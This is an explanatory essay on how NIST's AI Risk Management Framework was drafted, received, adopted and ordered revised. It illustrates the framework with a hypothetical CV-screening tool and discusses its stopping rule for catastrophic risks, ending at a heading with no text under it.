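# How NIST's AI Risk Management Framework was received

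## What is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and where does it stand now?

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published on 26 January 2023. It describes how an organisation that builds or uses AI systems can identify the harms those systems might cause, judge how serious those harms are and decide how to respond. Use of the framework is voluntary, and NIST, a measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce, has no power to fine a company that ignores it. Version 1.0 was still the only version in early December 2026, though NIST was revising it under a White House order from July 2025.

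The framework's scope is wide. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that generates outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that influence real or virtual environments. Credit-scoring models and chatbots both fit this definition, and the same framework applies to both, in any industry and in organisations of any size.

### Origins

Congress asked for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of that year's defence authorisation act. NIST attributes the framework's being voluntary to Congress's mandate, so the lack of penalties was not a choice the agency made during drafting.

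NIST began work in July 2021 with a formal request for information. It then published a concept paper and two full drafts for public comment, and held three workshops. According to NIST's release statement, the effort took 18 months and drew about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts from more than 240 organisations. Most of this happened before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which helps explain why NIST later wrote a separate companion for generative AI.

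The framework's executive summary gives two reasons for treating AI separately from other software. AI systems may learn from data that change over time, sometimes suddenly, so they can get worse in ways that are hard to understand. The harm they cause also often depends on who operates them, for what purpose and in what social setting, which no one can learn from the code alone.

### Risk, and how much of it to accept

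The framework defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Suppose one system misfiles a document every day and another has a small chance each year of exposing everyone's medical records. Both risks are worth managing, the first mainly because of its frequency and the second because of its severity. The framework gives no formula for weighing probability against severity.

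The framework also sets no acceptable level of risk. Each organisation chooses its own *risk tolerance*, meaning how much risk it is ready to bear in pursuit of its aims. There is some limit, since development and deployment should stop in cases such as severe harm already occurring or catastrophic risks being present, until the organisation can manage the risks. Below that limit, two organisations can follow the framework, measure the same risk and reach opposite decisions. The Roadmap that NIST issued alongside version 1.0 listed guidance on setting a reasonable tolerance as future work.

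### The seven trustworthiness characteristics

Part 1 of the framework names seven qualities of a trustworthy AI system. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine went through the definitions when the final text came out, and in shortened form they are as follows:

- **Valid and reliable:** objective evidence shows that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it performs without failure for a given time under given conditions.
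- **Safe:** under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- **Secure and resilient:** the system withstands unexpected events or changes in its surroundings, or degrades gracefully when it has to.
- **Accountable and transparent:** people who interact with the system can get information about it and its outputs. The text is less concrete on accountability, which varies with the legal setting and with each party's role.
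- **Explainable and interpretable:** people can learn how the system reached an output, and what that output means in context.
- **Privacy-enhanced:** the design protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity, for instance by using less personal data.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed:** the organisation looks for bias in institutions, in data and computation, and in human judgement.

These qualities can conflict. A more accurate model may be harder to interpret. When data are sparse, privacy-protecting techniques can make a system less accurate, which in turn affects decisions about fairness. Davis Wright Tremaine lists as one of the changes from the previous draft that NIST openly acknowledges such tensions. The final text says that an organisation should resolve them transparently and be able to justify the result, but it leaves the choice to the organisation. NIST also promises guidance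 on this in the Roadmap.

### The four functions, applied to a hiring tool

Part 2, which NIST calls the Core, sets out activities under four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation. The other three usually apply to a particular system. Map establishes the system's context and risks, Measure assesses those risks, and Manage prioritises them and acts on them. NIST divided the functions into 72 subcategories, each of which describes an outcome, such as documented roles, without prescribing how to achieve it.

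Hiring is a useful example because NIST's release statement mentions job applications as a place where AI affects people's lives, and the Roadmap suggests hiring as a subject for a *profile*, a version of the framework adapted to one technology, sector or use. In a hypothetical case, a retailer wants to buy a tool that scores CVs and passes roughly the top fifth to a recruiter. The retailer is the deployer, and the vendor that built the tool is the developer.

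**Govern.** Before buying the tool, the retailer names a manager who is accountable for it and has the authority to approve it or switch it off. The retailer identifies the employment and privacy laws that apply and adds the tool to an inventory of its AI systems. It requires the vendor to disclose test results and trains its recruiters in what the scores mean. It also sets a written risk tolerance that no group of applicants may pass at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. The retailer picked the 80% figure, which the framework does not supply.

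In the next step, **Map**, the retailer describes what the tool is for and where it will operate, including which vacancies and applicants it covers, what data it uses, and how much weight recruiters will give the score. It lists the people who could lose out, such as parents with gaps in their employment or disabled applicants with unusual work histories, and estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm. It also considers whether the task needs AI at all. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that developers and deployers can see different risks in the same product, and Map should bring out these differences. For example, the vendor may have tuned the tool on applications for office jobs, while the retailer mostly hires warehouse staff. The retailer records the intended use, the possible harms, and its estimates for each.

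**Measure.** The retailer now runs the tool on 1,000 past applications, half from men and half from women. The tool passes 120 of the men (24%) and 90 of the women (18%). The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaches the retailer's own limit. The retailer also checks whether the people who scored well turned out to be good employees, though it can do this only for those it hired.

The framework acknowledges two difficulties. First, there is no agreed baseline for comparing an AI system with human decision-makers. If the retailer's recruiters favoured men in the past, a tool's agreement with them doesn't show that it is fair. Second, some risks are hard to measure. A retailer that never collected data on ethnicity cannot directly calculate an ethnic gap in pass rates. The framework recommends documenting what the organisation could not measure, along with the methods and results of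 the tests it did run.

**Manage.** The retailer can drop the tool, restrict its use, have the vendor change it or accept the risk. Suppose the vendor finds that the tool penalises career breaks and removes that factor. On a second test 110 men and 100 women pass, a ratio of about 91%, and the retailer goes ahead with three conditions: a recruiter rereads a sample of rejected applications each month, applicants can ask for a human review, and the responsible manager receives reports of complaints. The file now holds the decision, the reasons for it, the monitoring plan and a statement of *residual risk*, the risk that remains after treatment, here including the untested ethnic gap. Davis Wright Tremaine describes residual risk as a new concept in the final version, documented partly to inform the people the system affects. If the retailer later uses the tool for management jobs, it should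 return to Map, because the context has changed.

The procedure would probably have caught the problem with career breaks, which a retailer that bought the tool based on a sales presentation might well have missed. But the result depended heavily on the 80% limit. If the retailer had chosen 70%, the original tool would have passed with equally orderly paperwork. The framework itself doesn't require an outside body to approve the limit or inspect the file. Version 1.0 also offered no formal legal protection for following it, although Davis Wright Tremaine thought that doing so could serve as evidence of good faith. Some later laws attach their own consequences to the framework.

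### The Playbook and the Generative AI Profile

The framework lists 72 outcomes without methods for achieving them, so NIST wrote a companion, the Playbook, which suggests actions, things to document and further reading for each subcategory. The Playbook is also voluntary, and users can take what suits them. According to its release-day bulletin, NIST issued the Playbook for public comment together with the framework and planned an updated version for spring 2023. The same bulletin announced the first two crosswalks, tables that match the framework's provisions to those of other documents. A crosswalk helps a company that already follows one set of rules find the overlap with another, but it makes neither set binding.

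The Roadmap calls profiles a primary way for organisations to share real examples of how they use the framework. NIST's best-known profile is its own. On 26 July 2024 it released the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. As NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page explains, the profile is meant to help organisations identify the risks particular to this technology and choose actions that fit their own goals. It covers twelve risk areas:

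- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, where a system confidently presents false content
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, which includes people relying on a system too much
- information integrity, which includes misinformation
- information security
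- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, meaning problems that enter through other companies' data, models or software

The profile then lists more than 200 suggested actions under the framework's existing functions and subcategories. If the retailer's hiring tool used a language model to summarise each CV, for example, the retailer would add confabulation to the harms listed under Map, because the model might invent a qualification or leave out a real one. Under Measure, the retailer would have to compare a sample of summaries with the original CVs.

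### The revision ordered in July 2025

NIST always intended to update the framework, but the revision now in progress has a political origin. On 23 July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which mainly aimed to remove barriers to AI innovation and adoption, as Andrews reported in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. In the plan, the White House told NIST, among other things, to revise the AI RMF by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, objected to that instruction, while business groups welcomed the plan as a whole.

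How much text the instruction affects depends on how broadly NIST reads it. An obvious candidate for change is a category under Govern in version 1.0 that gives priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. A broad reading of "climate change" could also cover a subcategory under Measure that calls for assessing the environmental impact of training AI models. It is less clear how the instruction applies to fairness. It does not mention bias testing, so on a narrow reading the retailer's comparison of men and women would stay unchanged. A broad reading could cover the executive summary's language about inequitable outcomes and perhaps the seventh characteristic itself. The instruction also mentions only the framework, so it is unclear what will happen to the Generative AI Profile, whose twelve risk areas include information integrity and environmental impacts.

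Public progress on the revision has been slow. In slides dated 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed a revised AI RMF among the work still ahead. It described version 1.0 as "being revised" on its framework page in June, and its resource site still listed a revised version as in progress in August. NIST appears not to have released a draft or final revision by early December 2026. Meanwhile, it has kept building on the existing text, releasing a concept note on 7 April 2026 for a new profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. Anyone who adopts or cites the framework today is therefore using the January 2023 wording, including the passages that the White House wants removed.

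The revised version may refer to AI as "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use under an executive order of 29 September 2026. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order justifies the new term as better capturing what the technology can do. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order applies the existing statutory definition of AI to the new term and does not require agencies to rewrite historical documents. NIST's own usage is mixed. In a bulletin of 9 November, NIST (2026) invites comments on a draft report about attacks on "SI systems", but its renamed topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its original name.

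## What did companies and advocacy groups praise and criticise?

When NIST released version 1.0 in January 2023, companies mostly praised it for being flexible and voluntary. Civil-rights and digital-rights groups liked much of the content, but some had told NIST during drafting that companies would not restrain themselves without enforcement. After the White House ordered a revision in July 2025, companies and advocates both defended the framework, but different parts of it.

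### Endorsements at the release

NIST collected 22 statements about the framework on its website, from companies, trade associations, nonprofits, a federal science agency and a philosophy professor. None of the statements criticises the framework's text. NIST introduced them by saying that the framework's success depends on widespread use.

Businesses often praised NIST's flexible approach. Google wrote that it had already worked in cybersecurity and privacy, and that it could adapt as AI changes. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, liked that NIST was aiming for a voluntary, "pro-innovation" framework. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, covered the launch event. There, Jordan Crenshaw, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that small businesses could adopt more of the framework as they grew, since they would face no penalty for leaving parts of it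 out.

Among the other signatories, Microsoft especially appreciated the focus on testing and on impact assessments, which are studies of whom a system might affect and how. IBM and the Chamber praised the open drafting process, and the Chamber wanted the rest of the federal government to copy it. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group, was pleased that the framework addresses discrimination. It had used concepts from the drafts to develop its own method for auditing AI systems in housing and lending, such as credit scoring and tenant screening. Outside NIST's collection, the World Privacy Forum called the framework a milestone that would help harmonise definitions within the US and across borders.

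There are reasons to discount these statements. NIST chose which ones to publish, and several signatories had helped with the drafting, including IBM, Workday and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Credo AI, which sells AI governance services, wrote that helping customers adopt the framework was critical to its mission. Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services each wrote that the framework matched what they were already doing. Endorsing it therefore required little change from them, and their statements are not evidence that the framework changed how they work.

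### Is the framework too general?

Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green who works on AI regulation, told VentureBeat on the day of the release that the framework was "so high-level and generic" that it was only a starting point for thinking about a specific product. He blamed its attempt to cover all of AI, because applications and their risks vary so much. For example, the same 72 subcategories apply to a hospital's X-ray reader and a retailer's CV scorer, although their errors have very different consequences.

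CSET saw the same generality as a strength. In its statement for NIST, it argued that AI risk management depends heavily on context, so each organisation will probably apply the framework in its own way. CSET thought the framework therefore needed only enough detail to build on, and that it had enough. CSET also planned to write guidance on customising profiles.

This reply works only if somebody does the customising. NIST has done some of this by writing the Generative AI Profile, and the US Treasury has since released a version for finance. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of the framework with ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act, also mentions community proposals for a profile covering autonomous systems that use tools. But a company whose product falls outside the existing profiles has to customise the framework itself. At the launch event, Alexandra Reeve Givens, president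 of the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the framework a good start but said that guidance would have to get "a lot more specific" before people could see themselves in it, giving the screening of job applicants as an example.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, said that the work of customising the framework falls hardest on small companies. Its *Feedback of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2022), on the second draft, objected that NIST had replaced specific examples in the framework with outside resources. EPIC expected companies without technical expertise either to claim compliance wrongly or to spend heavily on consultants. But Credo AI wrote that the framework offers valuable guidance to small and medium businesses because they often lack such expertise. Both could be right, since a small company might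 learn a lot from the framework and still have to pay a company like Credo AI to help apply it.

Later papers made the complaint more precise. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) describes the framework as "methodology-agnostic" because its Map function requires an organisation to put its risks in context but leaves it to find its own method. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) goes further, arguing that an organisation can follow the entire framework and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. It contrasts this with aviation, where regulators issue airworthiness certificates instead of asking airlines to map their risks.

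The hiring example supports this point, because the retailer had to set its own limit. It is less clear that NIST could have fixed the problem. An airworthiness certificate requires an agreed safety standard and a body with the authority to apply it. NIST has no licensing authority, and many uses of AI have no agreed standard. The paper calls for a different instrument, which could be added to the framework.

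Kjell Carlsson of Domino Data Lab told VentureBeat that many organisations would be tempted to give the framework to risk managers with no experience of AI, who would then impose it from the top down. He predicted that this would create a false sense of security and waste effort without reducing risk. He preferred to let data science teams develop and improve their own practices, an approach that also suits his employer, which sells software to those teams.

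The danger he describes is real, since a lenient limit would have let the retailer's original tool through. But the framework's value to a company depends on what the company would do without it. Andrew Burt, managing partner of the law firm BNH.AI, told VentureBeat that practitioners often felt they were working in the "Wild West", without widely accepted practices to follow. A company with strong data scientists and good habits may gain little from the framework, but one with no process probably gains something even from a generic list, provided somebody who understands the system does the testing.

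### The case for binding rules

On the day of the release, EPIC published a statement, *NIST Releases First Final Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), accepting that the guidance would improve business practices for most companies. EPIC also repeated its call for urgent regulation or legislation.

EPIC had argued in its 2022 comments that following the framework takes time and money, while ignoring it costs nothing. A company could even claim to follow it and benefit from NIST's reputation without doing any of the work. The checks under Measure wouldn't prevent this, it said, because companies carry them out internally, with no outside review or duty to publish the results. EPIC therefore asked NIST to write enforcement actions and penalties into the framework.

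Congress's mandate ruled out penalties, but NIST could meet EPIC's second request, for guidance that regulators could use to design their own enforcement. The complaint about generality matters here because a regulator can easily check whether a company ran a bias test, but will struggle to check whether it chose a sensible risk tolerance. EPIC made a similar connection when it praised the draft for recommending impact assessments, saying that specific recommendations give regulators clear standards to enforce. Making version 1.0 mandatory as written would therefore probably achieve less than its supporters might hope, because a company could comply by setting itself a lenient risk tolerance.

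In its comments on the second draft, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2022) called it "unrealistic" to expect a company voluntarily following the framework to decide whether to seek profit from a tool in which it has already invested. Without a regulator or a binding agreement with a third party, the ACLU expected companies to choose profit.

The ACLU also wanted much more guidance on when not to build or keep an AI system. It thought the draft treated shutting down a system as a drastic measure, when shutdowns should be routine. One of its examples was a hypothetical agency that might spend millions of dollars building a system to detect fraud in public benefits and millions more auditing it, then pay again to compensate people wrongly denied benefits. It could be cheaper for the agency to do without the system.

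The ACLU cited Amazon as a real example of responsible behaviour for scrapping a hiring tool that was biased against women. The ACLU also described the tool as inefficient, so Amazon lost little by dropping it, and the example seems to be only weak evidence against the claim that companies won't give up their own tools. The ACLU's scepticism about voluntary restraint is more convincing when a tool discriminates and makes money.

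The ACLU also objected that the draft gave people affected by AI a "consultative" role. It wanted them to be key decision-makers, able to opt out, correct false information and contest decisions. In the hiring example, the retailer alone picked the 80% limit, although the applicants bear most of the risk if it is too low.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said the same draft drew an "inappropriate equivalence" between economic risks and risks to civil and human rights. It also wanted organisations to have procedures for taking a system out of use once they find that it violates civil rights. Its example was predictive policing software built on data from police departments with known unfair practices. The foundation supported the draft's statement that development and deployment should cease when severe harms are occurring, and NIST kept that principle in version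 1.0.

None of these groups opposed the framework itself. EPIC, for instance, praised NIST for widening the range of risks to cover racial equity, the environment and civil society, and urged it to protect or strengthen those changes. The revision could now undo some of them.

### Responses to the revision order

The ACLU warned that the deletions the White House ordered in July 2025 could "preclude" developers from considering discriminatory harms and could dismantle some of the only existing safeguards against biased AI. *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025) contains statements from other groups, including one from Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who saw no reason to weaken the framework by deleting references to real risks.

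"Preclude" is probably too strong. The guidance is voluntary, so companies could still test for bias if the passage were deleted, and anti-discrimination law would still apply. More likely, fewer companies would test by default, because the guidance they follow would no longer prompt them to.

In 2022, the ACLU thought it unrealistic to rely on voluntary adherence, but it later described the framework as one of a small number of safeguards. These positions are compatible because a weak safeguard matters more when there are few others. In the later statement, the ACLU also objected to the administration's efforts to restrict state AI laws.

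A former official quoted in Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) pointed to a tension in the administration's policy. The administration made truth-seeking, including historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, a principle in its executive order on "woke" AI, but told NIST in its Action Plan to drop references to misinformation. Guidance on misinformation would seem to support truth-seeking.

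Business groups initially focused on parts of the plan other than the framework. In the statements that Iyer collected, TechNet, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association welcomed the plan or elements of it without mentioning the framework. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) was also positive in *White House AI Action Plan Helps Further AI Adoption* (2025). The framework had come up frequently in the public comments that preceded the plan, according to IAPP's *AI in every home*.

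According to BSA's *Industry Groups* (2026), ten trade groups, including TechNet, BSA and the American Bankers Association, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in February 2026 asking him to preserve the framework's core structure and functions. They stressed that companies had "invested heavily in implementing it". Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* (2026) reports that lobbyists expected a revision and did not find that unusual, but feared that a broad rewrite could upend companies' compliance work and prompt states to write their own risk frameworks.

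The trade groups wanted NIST to keep the four functions and the voluntary approach, and referred to "targeted modifications" to fit the administration's agenda. The advocates cared about the passages on discrimination and misinformation. NIST could satisfy most of the requests in the trade groups' letter by deleting those passages and leaving the rest alone.

The letter is nevertheless better evidence of use than the statements from 2023. Four of its signatories, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, BSA, CTIA and the Information Technology Industry Council, had praised the framework at its release. Three years later they were reporting costs that their members had already paid. The claim still comes from lobbyists with an interest in the outcome, and the quoted passages include no figure for the investment.

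### How much do organisations use it?

At the launch, Deputy Commerce Secretary Don Graves said that the framework's value would depend on whether companies used it and whether it changed their processes, cultures and practices. He said the "key question" was whether using it would lead to more trustworthy AI. Evidence of use and of changes within companies is easier to find than evidence that the framework makes AI more trustworthy.

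In a survey reported in OpenText and Ponemon Institute's *Managing risks and optimizing the value of AI, GenAI and agentic AI*, 43% of respondents said their organisation had adopted a risk-based approach to AI governance, one that identifies, assesses and reduces AI-related risks. Within this group, 27% said they used NIST's framework, 30% the ISO framework for AI systems and 22% both. These figures suggest more modest uptake than *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* does when it describes NIST's framework as "widely adopted".

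The report gives the three answers a combined total of 72%, but they add up to 79%. If the 27% leaves out organisations that use both frameworks, then 49% of the group use NIST's, or about 21% of all respondents. If the 27% already includes them, the share of all respondents falls to about 12%. These figures would also miss any organisations outside the 43% that use parts of the framework. OpenText sells information management and security software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The answers also don't show how thoroughly anyone uses the framework, since a company could say yes whether it had read it once or worked through all 72 subcategories.

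Finance has gone further than most sectors in adapting NIST's framework. Watson (2026), in *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment*, reports that the US Treasury released a Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework in February 2026. It adapts NIST's framework to the operations and regulation of financial institutions and emphasises accountability, transparency and resilience. This is the kind of customising CSET had in mind, and it partly answers Thompson's complaint, but its release doesn't show how many banks have adopted it.

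Unlike most other users of the framework, banks also have examiners who inspect them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, has published its own framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. The OCC suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more damage, and tells examiners to treat AI as adding to existing risks such as credit and compliance. It does not require banks to set a separate risk appetite for AI. Review by OCC examiners is closer to the outside review that EPIC wanted, but it rests on the OCC's existing authority, not on NIST's framework.

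Workday's *Using the AI Risk Management Framework* is the most detailed account of a single company's use of the framework. The company, which sells human resources and finance software to more than 10,000 organisations, says it first compared the framework's categories and subcategories with its existing controls to find areas to improve. It then wrote new guidelines for responsible AI and changed how it evaluates the risk of each product. Its product, legal, privacy and engineering teams documented who was responsible for what.

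Workday also says it set up an advisory board that includes its chief legal, technology and compliance officers, and clarified separate reporting lines for the people who build AI and the people who oversee it. It wrote a questionnaire for assessing AI tools bought from other developers, and was updating the data sheets it gives customers about its own tools. The retailer in the hiring example would want data sheets like these from its vendor.

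These are real changes in process, so the account is more than an endorsement. Technical teams also took part alongside the lawyers, unlike in the approach Carlsson feared. But Workday wrote the account itself, had helped to develop the framework and openly uses it to show customers how rigorous its governance is. NIST states in the same document that it does not validate or endorse any organisation's approach.

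Workday gives no figures on outcomes. It does not report, for example, whether gaps in pass rates between groups of job applicants narrowed, whether customers found fewer faults, or whether any product failed its new risk evaluation. The survey figures measure only adoption, so they do not resolve Graves's question either. To show that the framework reduces harm, a researcher would have to track errors, complaints or discriminatory outcomes before and after companies adopted it, and compare the results with those at similar companies that did not. Workday's account and the survey figures include no such comparison. They are evidence that some organisations use the framework and that it changed some of Workday's procedures, but not that it reduced harm.

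## Does the framework address catastrophic risks?

In version 1.0 of the framework, NIST tells organisations to stop developing and deploying an AI system when catastrophic risks are present. It leaves organisations to decide how likely a disaster has to be before the risk counts as present. Researchers who study extreme risks, such as mass deaths or the loss of human control over AI systems, have mostly supported the rule. They disagree about how much it can achieve without thresholds, an outside judge or penalties.

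### How the stopping passage changed

NIST raised the subject of catastrophic risk in December 2021, before it had drafted the framework. Its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) called for attention to the combined risk from unlikely events with severe consequences. It also mentioned "the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems", which means making sure such systems pursue the goals people intend.

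Some outside researchers wanted this emphasis. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, had answered NIST's request for information by asking for sensitivity to low-probability, high-severity risks. In *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper*, Aguirre, Brown and colleagues (2022) welcomed the mention of catastrophic scenarios. They were writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose aims include drawing attention to such risks.

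The first full draft, from March 2022, was less direct. In its discussion of risk, NIST wrote that when a system presents unacceptable risks, the question is whether to build or deploy it at all, but it did not mention catastrophes or tell anyone not to proceed. GovAI, a research organisation, asked for more emphasis on unlikely but severe risks, especially catastrophic risks to society.

The instruction to stop appeared in August 2022, in the second draft from NIST. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) kept it, with some changes:

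| | Second draft, August 2022 | Version 1.0, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| When the rule applies | "some cases where an AI system presents the highest risk" | "cases where an AI system presents unacceptable negative risk levels" |
| Examples | Imminent negative impacts, severe harms already occurring, catastrophic risks | The same three, but introduced by "such as", and the imminent impacts must be "significant" |
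| What to do | Stop development and deployment "in a safe manner" | Unchanged |
| When work can resume | When risks are "sufficiently mitigated" | When risks are "sufficiently managed" |

The change from "highest" to "unacceptable" probably matters most. Each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, so it has considerable influence over when the rule applies. NIST gives catastrophic risk as an example of an unacceptable level, so an organisation can't consistently accept a risk it has labelled catastrophic, but it can avoid using that label.

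The change from "mitigated" to "managed" could also loosen the rule. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, but the concept paper's options for managing a risk also included transferring or accepting it. A developer that insures itself against a disaster transfers some of the cost without making the disaster less likely. The word "sufficiently" presumably excludes this, but NIST does not explain what counts as sufficient.

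The passage usefully covers development as well as deployment. A rule about deployment alone would not cover a dangerous model stolen before release.

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the web copy of this part of the framework, still has the version 1.0 wording. The White House's order to revise the framework does not mention catastrophic risk, so it does not require NIST to delete the rule.

### The Berkeley proposal

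The most detailed attempt to add to the framework was *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), by Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks, Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley. They drafted guidance for NIST to insert because they assumed that NIST might not write its own in-depth guidance on catastrophic risks for version 1.0. NIST had shown that it was open to the subject, but it had limited resources. It had also said that it needed guidance people could act on, not only principles, and that catastrophic risks made this difficult.

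They restricted themselves to pieces that were small, separable from one another and compatible with the risk management that companies already do. They also wanted each piece to remain safe to use for about ten years. Four topics seemed to qualify:

- identifying unintended uses and misuses of a system, as well as its intended use
- including factors that could lead to catastrophe when assessing risks and impacts
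- identifying and reducing harms to human rights
- reporting risk factors and incidents to users, incident databases and others

For misuse, they described a procedure in which a team that includes security staff lists the ways an attacker or an ordinary user could cause harm with the system, deliberately or by accident. The team does this at every major stage from planning to decommissioning, and revisits the list at least once a year. The organisation then includes each case in its risk assessment and considers which uses to prohibit.

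A proposed scale for catastrophic risks rates the size of an impact separately from its probability, so a team could flag a possible catastrophe before knowing how likely it was. Most of the scale comes from NIST's own guide to assessing information security risks, with added factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society.

The harder topics left for later versions included a profile for general-purpose AI, and ways to measure how well a system's objectives match its designers' goals and how far it could improve itself.

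The four commented on the second draft with Mark Nitzberg, also of Berkeley. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) asked NIST to keep the stopping passage and pointed out that NIST's security guidance already had a rating for a "catastrophic adverse effect". NIST kept the passage, with the changes shown above.

Some smaller requests also match the final text. NIST used the group's proposed sentence about tracking emergent risks almost word for word. The group also suggested adding "abuse/misuse" to a passage on security, where version 1.0 refers to "abuse or misuse". It wanted the Map function to cover beneficial uses beyond the intended one, and the final text of Map mentions "potentially beneficial uses". These matches don't prove that the Berkeley comments caused the changes. GovAI, for example, had also raised misuse, though it wanted a separate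 trustworthiness characteristic for it, which NIST did not create.

NIST did not adopt the catastrophic-impact scale. In the February 2023 revision of their paper, Barrett and colleagues credited the framework with prompting organisations to consider risks to society as a whole, but observed that it had so far treated catastrophic risks more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed guidance.

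The Berkeley researchers then developed the general-purpose profile themselves. They published a first version in November 2023 and have since extended the work to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Such profiles fill a gap. Suppose the retailer in the hiring example buys a CV tool built on a large language model. In Map, the retailer would look for harms to job applicants, but it would have no reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon, and no good way to find out. Only the model's developer is well placed to find out, and it has to consider uses that neither it nor the retailer intends.

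### The case for a general process

The Future of Life Institute, which had taken part in the drafting, supported the framework at its release. In its statement for NIST, it called the work "a crucial step in fostering a culture of risk identification and mitigation" and praised the commitment to keep updating it. It hoped that organisations would consider the long-term implications of AI, and warned that failing to do so could have "existential effects". The institute did not claim in the statement that the framework was enough to prevent such effects, so the statement is best read as support for a first step.

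Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) made a fuller argument for starting from the framework in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*. They compared three ways to organise safety work at frontier companies, which build the most capable models: listing the functions a company has to perform, as NIST does, assigning safety work to each stage of development, or cataloguing attackers' methods. They recommended beginning with functions because NIST's framework and its supplements were the most developed material available. They also argued that general measures, such as good governance and protection against insiders, help against dangers that nobody has yet identified.

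The best reason to think a general process can cover extreme risks is that a company that uses one well can notice and respond to dangerous capabilities that are on no list. In January 2023, NIST could not have listed every such capability, and any list would soon have been out of date. The framework's definition of risk also covers harm to society and the planet, so extreme risks are within its scope even where NIST does not name them.

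But Ee and colleagues did not think the framework was sufficient. They wanted NIST or an industry body to decide which of the framework's activities matter most for frontier developers, and to write a detailed catalogue of safety measures. NIST's cybersecurity catalogue has about 1,000 measures, and they knew of no equivalent for AI. They also acknowledged that with a list of functions it can be hard to tell whether a company has covered the relevant threats.

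They illustrated the need for several layers of protection with a 1961 accident in which an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. Three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb failed or became ineffective, and only a low-voltage switch prevented a detonation. A company that relied on NIST's stopping rule alone would also depend on a single safeguard, which works only if managers recognise the danger in time and are willing to act.

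### Ranking an unlikely disaster

Suppose a developer can fix only one of two problems before it releases a system. A flaw in the system's medical advice has a 50% chance of causing 20 deaths. A weakness in its safeguards has a 1-in-10,000 chance of helping someone to start an epidemic that kills a million people. One way to compare them is to multiply each probability by the number of deaths:

- medical flaw: 0.5 × 20 = 10 expected deaths
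- epidemic: 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 expected deaths

The epidemic should come first by a wide margin. But if its probability is 1 in a million, its expected deaths fall to 1 and the medical flaw should come first. The order switches when the epidemic's probability is 1 in 100,000, where both problems have 10 expected deaths.

The developer therefore has to know whether the true probability is above or below 1 in 100,000, and it probably can't find out. It can test the medical advice on thousands of past cases, but it can't do the same for an epidemic that has never happened. Even with independent trials, it would need about 30,000 without a disaster to be 95% confident that the probability per trial was below 1 in 10,000, and about 300,000 to be equally confident that it was below 1 in 100,000.

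The alternative is to split the disaster into steps, such as the model giving useful help and the attacker having the necessary skills, and estimate the probability of each. Small disagreements then multiply. If two analysts differ by a factor of three on each of four steps, always in the same direction, their final estimates will differ by a factor of 81, nearly the gap between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

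In version 1.0, NIST added that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. This is correct, so the developer should not treat the unmeasured epidemic as having zero probability. But it doesn't tell the developer what to do instead. One company could document that it was unable to measure the risk and then fix the medical flaw. Another could decide that preventing a possible million deaths comes first, whatever the odds. Both would have followed the framework. NIST also says that risks of serious injury or death call for the most urgent attention, but that applies to both problems.

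The stopping rule has the same problem. If any chance of a catastrophe means that a catastrophic risk is "present", the rule might halt almost every highly capable model. NIST probably did not intend this, since it also warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive. If the catastrophe has to be likely, the rule would ignore a 1-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths. The threshold has to lie somewhere between these readings, and NIST leaves each organisation to decide where. It concedes that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" where questions about risk tolerance remain unresolved.

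### Thresholds and an outside judge

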